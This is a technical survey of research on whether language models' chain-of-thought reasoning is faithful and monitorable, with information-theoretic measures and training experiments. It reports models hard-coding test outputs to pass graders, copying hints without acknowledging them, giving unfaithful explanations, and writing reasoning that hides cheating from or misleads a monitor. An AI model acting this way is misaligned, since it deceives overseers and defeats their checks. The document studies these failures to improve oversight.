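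The exaggeration removes almost no information, since a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, but it misleads a receiver who takes the message at face value. Honesty, unlike mutual information, depends on whether the adviser believes what it says. An adviser that only ever said "the number is between 0 and 1" would be honest but give the receiver no information.

An honest message isn't always more useful to the receiver than an exaggerated one, either. At a bias of 0.12, even a receiver who believes the exaggerated number has an average squared error of about 0.014. A receiver who is truthfully told only whether the actual number is above or below 0.26 has an average squared error of about 0.035.

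The measurements also depended heavily on the decoder that turned messages into numbers. When the researchers told the models how many intervals to use, GPT-5.5 often stated the seven correct intervals for the smallest bias. The planned decoder mixed up the intervals' labels and endpoints, and with it GPT-5.5's messages measured as carrying 17% of the information. With a corrected decoder, the figure was 54%. The researchers found the mistake by reading the intervals directly from the text, and they recommend including a check like this, which doesn't rely on a decoder.

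With that hint, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium unprompted, but they had no reason to, because the experiment's receiver learned to correct for the bias and the adviser would have done worse by being vague than it did by exaggerating. So the results don't show what these models would do where being vague is the better strategy.

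## Measuring whether an answer passes through the stated reasoning

A language model's chain of thought can be informative about its answer without being a true account of how the model reached it, though people often read it as one. A reader may be able to predict the answer from the reasoning even if the model got the answer some other way.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they led to it. The explanation doesn't have to mention every internal computation.

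A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 partly by looking up a rough sum for numbers of about that size, but its explanation described only the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying. In other tests, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt, and models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

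Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. A model might write that a triangle's longest side is 16, then use the correct value of 13 without saying so and get the perimeter right. Another might follow a mistaken step to a wrong answer, but its reasoning would still be faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step depends on earlier steps that it doesn't logically need. Answers with more of this hidden dependence were more uncertain (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80), but they weren't consistently more likely to be wrong.

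### Three conditions

Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer. Jia and colleagues want the prompt to influence the answer along the path P → C → A, with no direct shortcut from P to A. They set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A|C) is low, so the reasoning nearly settles the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P;A|C) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known.
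- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose a prompt contains a yes/no question and a hint. The correct answer and the hint are each "yes" half the time, independently of each other.

| What the model does | H(A\|C) | I(P;A\|C) | Does changing the reasoning change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the correct answer in its reasoning and gives it | 0 bits | 0 bits | yes |
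| Works out the correct answer in its reasoning, then copies the hint | 1 bit | 1 bit | no |
| Writes something vague and answers at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | no |
| Picks an answer from the prompt, writes a justification that states it, then answers from the prompt | 0 bits | 0 bits | no |

The third model's reasoning is complete but not sufficient. The fourth model's reasoning is complete and sufficient but not necessary, because the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written.

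Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent. That isn't quite right for the first two, because

I(P;A|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|P,C) ≤ H(A|C),

so perfectly sufficient reasoning is automatically complete. After reinforcement learning, a model is often nearly certain of its answer given the prompt and its reasoning. The term H(A|P,C) is then close to zero, and the two conditions almost coincide.

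### Estimating them

The estimates can still differ from the true values. For sufficiency, Jia and colleagues show the reasoning to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its prediction. This measures how confident the reference model is, not whether it predicts the answer actually given. When the second model in the table works out "yes" and then copies "no" from the hint, the reference model would be confident of "yes", so its entropy would be near zero, although the true H(A|C) is 1 bit.

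For completeness, they compute the model's answer probabilities twice, once normally and once with the answer tokens blocked from attending to the prompt. The measure is the KL divergence between the two:

KL-DE = KL( p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C) ).

Suppose the model answers "no" with probability 95% when it can see the hint and 10% when it can't, a divergence of 2.88 bits. If the divergence were similar for every prompt, the average would be about 2.88 bits, even though a yes/no answer can carry at most one bit of information. If the blocked model's answer depended only on the words of the reasoning, the average divergence would be an upper bound on I(P;A|C), though sometimes a loose one.

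However, the model attended to the prompt while writing its reasoning, so its internal states at the reasoning tokens can hold information about the prompt that the written reasoning leaves out. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASE* that blocking attention does not remove this information. KL-DE can therefore be low even when a hint reaches the answer through those states. To test whether the reasoning is necessary, Jia and colleagues instead block attention from the answer to the reasoning and again measure how much the probabilities change.

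The gradient-based measures need only one normal run. For each token t, let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to that token's embedding, which shows how strongly a tiny change there would affect the answer's probability. Then

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum over all tokens),
Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the reasoning) / (sum over all tokens).

If the sums are 60 for the prompt, 30 for the reasoning and 10 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.60 and Grad-Nec is 0.30. A lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec count as more faithful. Because the scores are based on sums, padding the reasoning could improve both. If the reasoning becomes four times as long and its average gradient per token stays the same, Grad-DE falls to 0.32 and Grad-Nec rises to 0.63.

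Jia and colleagues tested the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but the KL measure of necessity put the two models in the wrong order. In a separate check, KL-DE varied erratically when answers were nearly certain, so the researchers rely mainly on the gradient measures. With only two models to rank, though, a measure that ordered them at random would be right half the time.

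### Training the answer to go through the reasoning

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models more faithful during reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to each prompt, a program scores the answers, and an update makes the better responses more likely. They left the sampling and scoring alone and changed only the update, in four alternative ways:

| Method | Change to the update |
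|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but learning signals can't pass back along that connection |
| CoT Gradient | Weights learn only from their effects at reasoning tokens |
| FACT | Training adds a small disturbance to the prompt's internal representation, in the direction that most increases the loss |

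In the first task, Gemma3-1B was trained on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt. The guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made it clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong.

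In the second task, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty programs and earned its reward by passing tests it could see. It learned to hard-code the expected outputs in a lookup table. Its pass rate soon reached nearly 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden ones. Ordinary training and the gradient mask almost never produced reasoning that showed the lookup table, while the other three methods often did. None of them stopped the cheating. The 12-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

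The third task tested whether the effect carries over to situations absent from training. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems without hints, then tested on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as the model trained the ordinary way. When it did, its reasoning reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement held steady. Both rates fell during ordinary training. CoT Gradient did not visibly reduce accuracy on problems without hints. The two masking methods required too much compute to run here, because the extra compute they need grows with the square of the text's length.

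It is unclear how far such gains extend to other definitions of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares measures that edit the reasoning with measures that make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. It finds that the two kinds are related but asymmetric, so training on one may not improve the other equally.

### Text as the only path

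*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter design. The model reads the question P and writes its reasoning C. The program then removes the question, and the model has to predict the answer A from the reasoning alone. This design guarantees completeness, meaning that I(P;A|C) is exactly zero, whatever the reasoning contains.

The reward is

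log π(correct answer | C) − log π′(correct answer | C′),

where π is the model in training and π′ is a frozen copy of the original, which writes its own reasoning C′. If the correct answer has a probability of 50% after the new reasoning and 5% after the original's, the reward is 3.32 bits. The second term doesn't depend on the model in training. On average, therefore, the reward is Barber and Agakov's decoder bound on the mutual information between the reasoning and the correct answer, shifted by a constant.

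The table compares Llama-3.1-8B trained this way with a version that can still see the question when it answers.

| Benchmark | Before training | Answers from the reasoning alone | Also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
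| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the drop on MMLU and GSM8K. The gains over the untrained model are harder to interpret because the reasoning had a limit of 50 to 150 tokens. In one example, the untrained model used all its tokens on general advice about adding numbers.

When Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning, models given only the reasoning lost 8.9 points more accuracy on average than models that were also given the question. The design partly guarantees this, since the first group had no other information to use. A more informative test checked whether the reasoning had become a private code. The same network writes and reads the reasoning, and relabelling words doesn't change mutual information, so the network could use words with altered meanings. But as Llama's reasoning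 improved on GSM8K, it also helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much older GPT-2 predict the answers, which is good evidence that the words kept their ordinary meanings.

Wang and colleagues worry that requiring the text alone to determine the answer from the start could produce reasoning that simply gives the answer away. Their method, CASE, trains the model on examples with altered reasoning, misleading hints or a missing question. When the model answers, CASE blocks its attention to the question but keeps the internal states at the reasoning tokens. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE scored 37% higher on a composite of four faithfulness tests than the best alternative in each setting, with about the same accuracy.

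Most of that improvement seems to come from the block. For Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, the composite was 0.17 originally, 0.22 with the training alone, 0.63 with the block alone and 0.65 with both. Two of the four tests replace or shorten the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, which is to be expected if the model can't look at the question. Removing the question entirely, as Viteri and colleagues do, gave a composite of only 0.37 and slightly lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the internal states that the block preserves. Those states may carry information about the question that a reader of the text can't see.

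### Stating the answer or repeating the question

Suppose a text-only model has to add 17 and 25. It could write "The answer is 42", or it could write "What is 17 + 25?" and do the sum when it answers. Both texts are sufficient if the model adds correctly, and both are complete because the prompt provides no further information about the answer. They are also necessary, since changing 42 to 43 in the first, or 25 to 26 in the second, would change the answer. Yet neither text describes the addition, which the model does before writing the first text or after writing the second.

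Milder versions appear in the experiments. After training to continue Wikipedia articles, Viteri and colleagues' model wrote a "compressed text" that mostly repeated the opening of the article. In Jia and colleagues' code task, CoT Gradient produced reasoning that described some inputs as unhandled and then presented the lookup table as a corrected version. This counts as revealing the cheat, but the reasoning only drafts the answer, without explaining why the model chose it. A monitor that also reads the final program would see the table there anyway. In the arithmetic task, reasoning counts as mentioning the guess if it contains the guessed number. Any correct calculation will contain that number when the guess is right, and when the model follows a wrong guess, stating the answer is enough to count as a mention.

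Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that their design ensures only that the written reasoning is sufficient to produce the answer, and that a model could work out the answer before writing anything. They consider this unlikely because hard problems need more computation than the model can do while reading the question. A length limit also prevents the model from copying long passages. The protection from problem difficulty weakens as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down, and it is already absent on some tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read the final answer from a model's activations before the reasoning began.

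In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) found some evidence that answers depend more on the stated reasoning when problems are harder. They replaced the internal states at reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning, and checked whether this hurt the answer more than the same replacement at other tokens. On school mathematics, problems that needed more calculation tended to show a larger effect. On 20 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B showed no effect at any layer. They caution that a small effect at one layer may mean only that earlier layers had already moved the information elsewhere.

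Damaging the reasoning text at random can't settle whether a model uses the steps or just the stated answer. In the addition task, replacing 20% of the characters made about half of the correct answers wrong. Viteri and colleagues take this as evidence that every digit in the calculation matters, but a model that only copied the stated total could do about as badly. The totals usually have three digits, and if each character has a 20% chance of being replaced, at least one of the three changes 49% of the time.

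A better test changes the steps and leaves out any statement of the answer. In one task from *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model fills in a true/false rubric for a student's work and then gives a score. The researchers flip entries in the rubric and check whether the score changes to the value the new entries imply. A model that had decided on a score in advance would fail. Passing shows that the model used the rubric, though it may have filled in the rubric for reasons it doesn't state.

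## Rewarding mutual information between reasoning and output

Reasoning can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. For example, reasoning that reveals that a program cheats on its tests is useful even if the model would have written the same program without it. Anwar and colleagues study this weaker property, monitorability, and train models on a reward meant to protect it.

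P is again the prompt and C is the reasoning. A is now any output, such as an answer or a program. Y is a property of the output that the monitor should detect, such as whether the program cheats. Y depends only on P and A.

### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

Compare the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. The difference in their accuracy, δ, is the uplift from reading the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues prove that

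0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;C|P)),

with the mutual information in nats. The best monitor picks the likeliest value of Y, so its accuracy is the largest probability in its prediction. Reading the reasoning can't raise that probability by more than the total change in the prediction. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the total change to the square root of twice the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the reasoning. The average of that divergence is I(Y;C|P).

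Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, and the best monitor of its reasoning is right 90% of the time. The uplift is 40 percentage points. The reasoning carries 0.531 bits (0.368 nats) about cheating, so the bound is 86 points. Because probabilities sum to one, no single probability can account for more than half of the total change, so halving the bound is valid and gives 43 points, close to the actual uplift of 40.

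The information a monitor needs rises steeply with the accuracy required. For the same evenly balanced property, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.119 bits to be right 70% of the time and 0.919 bits to be right 99% of the time.

A developer usually can't list every property worth monitoring, so the training objective is I(A;C|P), which doesn't mention Y. The two quantities are related by

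I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|P,Y).

This follows from expanding the information that C gives about A and Y together in two ways, starting with A or with Y. One of the four resulting terms is zero because the reasoning gives no further information about Y once the prompt and output are known.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the reasoning carries no information about the output, it carries none about cheating. Mutual information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for any uplift, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a model makes four independent choices, each with two equally likely options: whether to cheat, whether to use recursion, whether to add comments and whether to use long variable names. Reasoning that reveals only whether the model cheats carries one bit about the program, while reasoning that reveals only the other three choices carries three bits but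 is useless for detecting cheating. Training that moved the model from the first kind of reasoning to the second would triple the objective and remove all the uplift.

Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds information to the reasoning and never removes any, no property becomes harder for an ideal monitor to detect, and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this condition in practice.

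### Two errors a real monitor makes

An ideal monitor knows exactly how the model turns reasoning into output and how to judge the result. A real one has to approximate both. Let q(A|P,C) be its prediction of the output and v(Y|P,A) its judgement of a given output, and let π and g be the true versions. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where

ε ≤ E[KL(π(A|P,C) ‖ q(A|P,C))] + E[KL(g(Y|P,A) ‖ v(Y|P,A))].

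The KL divergence between π and q is the information gap. A monitor that can't read French has a large information gap when the reasoning is in French, even if it would recognise a cheating program at once. The divergence between g and v is the elicitation error. A monitor might predict every line of the program and still fail to identify it as cheating. The bound is loose, since a total of 0.1 nats allows a loss of 45 percentage points, but it separates two problems that need different solutions. A developer can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs, and can reduce the elicitation error by using a more capable monitor or clearer instructions.

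If the model monitors itself, the information gap is zero, because the monitor is the same model that produces the output from the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have a limited ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

An ideal monitor that reads the output can never do worse than one that reads only the reasoning, because both are checking for a property of the output. But the reasoning may be easier for real monitors to interpret. For example, the sentence "I will return the expected values for these tests" takes less skill to assess than 50 lines of code.

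### A reward from sixteen samples

The objective is the average of log π(A|C,P) − log π(A|P). As with constitutions, the second term is the hard one, because it averages over all the reasoning the model might have written. The reinforcement-learning method already samples 16 responses to each prompt, so Anwar and colleagues average over those. For response i,

Î_i = log π(a_i|c_i,P) − log [ (1/16) Σ_k π(a_i|c_k,P) ].

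This estimate is InfoNCE with the model's own probabilities as scores, so it can't exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Suppose the model gives a program a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 samples of reasoning. The average over all 16 is 0.097, so the estimate is log₂(0.8/0.097), or about 3.05 bits.

The reward is the estimate divided by the number of tokens in the output, multiplied by a constant a, and capped at b. Without the division, longer outputs could get higher rewards. In the first experiment below, a is 20 and b is 0.5. If the program in the example is 100 tokens long, its 3.05 bits are 0.021 nats per token, and the reward is 0.42.

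### Three tasks that can be cheated

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks with imperfect graders:

- MBPP consists of short Python exercises. The model sees two tests and earns its reward by passing them, while a third test stays hidden.
- BigMath consists of hard mathematics problems. The grader accepts the right answer, but also any negative number.
- In Lean 4, the model translates a mathematical statement into a formal language. It earns its reward if the translation compiles, even if the result is trivial and has lost the original meaning.

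The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. A separate Qwen model of the same size served as the monitor and saw the prompt and reasoning but not the output. Some runs added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest. The "oracle" runs also rewarded the model whenever the monitor's verdict was correct, which requires labels that the mutual-information reward doesn't need. In the table, cheating means satisfying the imperfect grader but failing the true standard.

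| Reward | MBPP: cheating | MBPP: monitor correct | BigMath: cheating | BigMath: monitor correct | Lean 4: cheating | Lean 4: monitor correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 95.7% | 92.5% | 99.1% | 31.9% | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 96.9% | 6.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 94.3% | 25.8% | 51.2% |
| Task, monitor and oracle | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 6.3% | 80.8% |

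Reasoning became less revealing on BigMath and Lean 4 under task reward alone, and even less revealing on all three tasks under monitor pressure. Adding the mutual-information reward greatly reduced cheating on all three, plausibly because the monitor's reward favours honest-looking plans and the mutual-information reward favours outputs that follow from the plan.

The monitor became more accurate mainly because the models cheated less. On MBPP, a monitor that ignored the reasoning and always answered "not cheating" would have been right 28% of the time under monitor pressure and 88% of the time once the mutual-information reward was added. The real monitor scored 28.5% and 88.9%. On BigMath and Lean 4 with the new reward, the constant answer would have scored 99% and 74%, compared with the real monitor's 94% and 51%. The drop in cheating is a good result, but the higher accuracy isn't evidence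 of uplift, which is what the theory is about.

Models trained with the new reward met the true standard less often than models trained directly on it. They met it on 71% of MBPP problems, 19% of BigMath problems and 23% of Lean 4 problems, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% under direct training.

Other evidence bears more directly on the reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had proposed that a language model score reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the output). Legibility was above 3.9 for every reward tested. Coverage varied much more:

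| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Coverage rose most on Lean 4 and barely at all on BigMath. Under monitor pressure, coverage on BigMath was already high, but the monitor was right only 6% of the time, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that a monitor will succeed. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness or replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring. They also recommend using the scores only on tasks hard enough to require reasoning. MBPP may not meet this condition, since the original Qwen model solved 68.4% of the problems without reasoning and 69.4% with it.

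### The weaker result on Lean 4

On Lean 4, a quarter of the outputs still involved cheating, and the monitor was right only half the time. A repeat with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model ended similarly, with cheating in 18% of outputs and the monitor right 51% of the time. Cheating had risen from 5% during that training, but it rose to 83% under task reward alone.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that the reward worked less well on Lean 4 because mutual information and monitor accuracy were only weakly related there. Under monitor pressure, the rank correlation between the two over training was 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath, but −0.1 on Lean 4. Adding the mutual-information reward reduced the correlations on MBPP and BigMath to 0.35 and 0.04. They take this as a sign that the reward keeps reasoning informative despite the monitor. It could also mean that the estimate became less reliable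 once training optimised it, or that monitor accuracy no longer varied much.

The final estimates are also a poor guide in other ways. On Lean 4, the estimate was slightly higher under monitor pressure (0.023 nats per token) than under task reward alone (0.019), although the monitor did much worse. On BigMath, the estimate was negative in both conditions, which true mutual information can't be. Dividing by output length may be responsible, because it gives more weight to short outputs.

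The clearest evidence that copying can raise the estimate also comes from Lean 4. The reasoning contained the complete output word for word in 53% of responses after training with the mutual-information reward, and in none after training on the true standard. Anwar and colleagues interpret the copies as drafts, since the model often wrote a candidate translation partway through its reasoning and corrected it in about 5% of responses. Most of the copied drafts therefore went into the answer unchanged. Removing the copied text hardly changed the monitor's accuracy on any of the three tasks, so copying doesn't explain the monitor's results, but it may explain some of the increase in coverage on Lean 4.

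### Why a consistent model earns nothing

Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty it removes, so

I(A;C|P) ≤ H(A|P).

If a model always gives the same right answer to a question, H(A|P) is zero and so is the reward, however clear and honest the reasoning. Suppose instead that a model answers a yes/no question correctly only some of the time, and its reasoning always states which answer it will give. As its accuracy rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits to 0.081 bits, so less reward is available as the model improves.

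The problem is worse for individual responses. Suppose the final answer is 42 in 15 of 16 responses and 41 in the other, and each response's reasoning makes its own answer certain and the other answer impossible. Each response with the answer 42 receives a reward of log₂(16/15), or 0.093 bits, while the one with 41 receives the full 4 bits. Training favours responses that receive more reward than the rest of their group, so this reward on its own would favour the unusual answer, even if it is wrong.

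The task reward and the cap limit this. On MBPP, passing the visible tests earns 1 and the mutual-information reward can add at most 0.5, so an odd program that fails can't score higher than one that passes. When Anwar and colleagues set the cap too high for a smaller Qwen model, performance fell, and many of its outputs contained no usable code. They describe these outputs as degenerate completions that maximised mutual information. A cap that was too low failed to prevent cheating. The best values of a and b differed between models, and choosing them well requires knowing how often a model cheats, so the method depends more on labels than its reward formula does.

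With a long output, H(A|P) also includes variation in wording. A model that always reaches the same conclusion could still earn some reward by varying its explanation in ways that its reasoning predicts. The reasoning would then be informative about the rest of the output rather than about the property that matters.

### Telling the model about the reward

To see whether a more capable model would exploit the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA's science questions. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the grader rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. In another, they described the estimator and how to exploit it. They then used a language model to judge whether each response showed a deliberate attempt to game the grader.

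| Training reward | Prompt | Accuracy | Estimate | Answer repeated in reasoning | Explicit gaming | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | standard | 81.6% | 0.051 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.81 |
| Mutual information | says predictability is rewarded | 91.3% | 0.064 | 55.1% | 0.9% | 3.52 |
| Mutual information | describes the estimator | 90.0% | 0.058 | 26.0% | 1.1% | 3.81 |
| Task | standard | 91.4% | 0.039 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.82 |

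Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. They explain that the estimator compares independent responses to the same prompt, so an output must be predictable from its own reasoning and hard to predict from the reasoning in the other samples. If all 16 responses give the same answer, repeating it earns nothing. To exploit the reward, a model would have to vary its outputs across samples it can't see while keeping each one predictable from its own reasoning. The model's outputs were about as similar to one another under all three prompts, so there was no sign of this.

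The explanation is sound for questions where the samples agree, but when they disagree, repeating the answer could help. The prompt that produced the most repetition also had the lowest coverage and an estimate about a quarter higher than the standard prompt's. The judge looked for a visible intention to exploit the grader, so the figure of about 1% may leave out responses that repeated the answer without explanation.

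With the standard prompt, accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower than under task reward. The output-entropy limit may explain part of the loss, because the reward doesn't favour consistent answers. It can't explain all of it, because with the two prompts that described the grading, accuracy was about as high as under task reward.

### Reasoning that only the model can read

The reward uses the model's own probabilities to measure how well its reasoning predicts its output, so it ignores the information gap. Reasoning that the model can interpret but the monitor can't may therefore receive as much reward as plain English, which is another consequence of relabelling invariance.

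Anwar and colleagues looked for this in a further experiment with simple equations, where a 3-billion-parameter model earned reward for being right when the monitor predicted it would be wrong. They added the mutual-information reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly every equation in clear steps. Three runs had mixed results. In the fifth, the estimated mutual information was by far the highest, but the monitor couldn't follow the reasoning and the model solved few equations. That model's failure at the task is reassuring, but a more capable model might solve the equations with reasoning the monitor can't follow. The researchers suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, but expect this to make estimation and training harder.

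In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) try a different fix, training for mutual information in a separate stage without a task or monitor reward. They limit how far the model may move from its original way of turning a given piece of reasoning into an output, which discourages it from giving its reasoning new private meanings. They also cap the reward within each group of responses, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

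They started from a model that cheated on 86% of MBPP problems and whose cheating the monitor almost never caught:

| Training | Cheats | Correct | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, more than two-thirds of the programs failed even the visible tests, so they were neither cheats nor correct. Rewarding mutual information alone moved the model away from cheating but not reliably towards working code. A table of expected test results looks much the same whatever reasoning comes before it, so it gets little reward, but so does any other program that the reasoning doesn't help to predict.

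With the limit, nearly half of the programs were correct. The monitor was right about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for always answering "not cheating". This is better evidence of uplift than the original experiments provide, although the monitor still missed most of the cheats. Training also helped in tests on three sets of harmful requests, where two monitors predicted from partial reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. Their balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, and a drop in unsafe behaviour can't by itself raise the score.

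### Where the reward and completeness disagree

Jia and colleagues' completeness condition requires I(P;A|C) to be close to zero. Suppose two models receive yes/no questions, each with a hint that is right half the time. Half of the correct answers are "yes", and so are half of the hints.

One model works out the correct answer, states it in its reasoning and always replies with it in the same words. The other writes the same correct reasoning but copies its answer from the hint without saying so. In its reasoning, it also picks a formal or casual style at random, then uses that style in its reply.

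| Model | Reasoning and output, given the prompt: I(A;C\|P) | Prompt and output, given the reasoning: I(P;A\|C) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its working | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copies the hint and announces its style | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The mutual-information reward gives a higher score to the model that copies the hint, while completeness favors the model that follows its working. The reward compares different responses to the same prompt, so it can't detect an influence that is the same in all of them, such as a hint the model always copies. Completeness detects the hint's influence because it compares different prompts, and the answer changes when the hint does.

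A developer could pursue both. Jia and colleagues point out that their training methods are compatible in principle with methods that change the reward. In this example, a penalty on I(P;A|C) would discourage copying the hint, but the model would still get the mutual-information reward for announcing its style.
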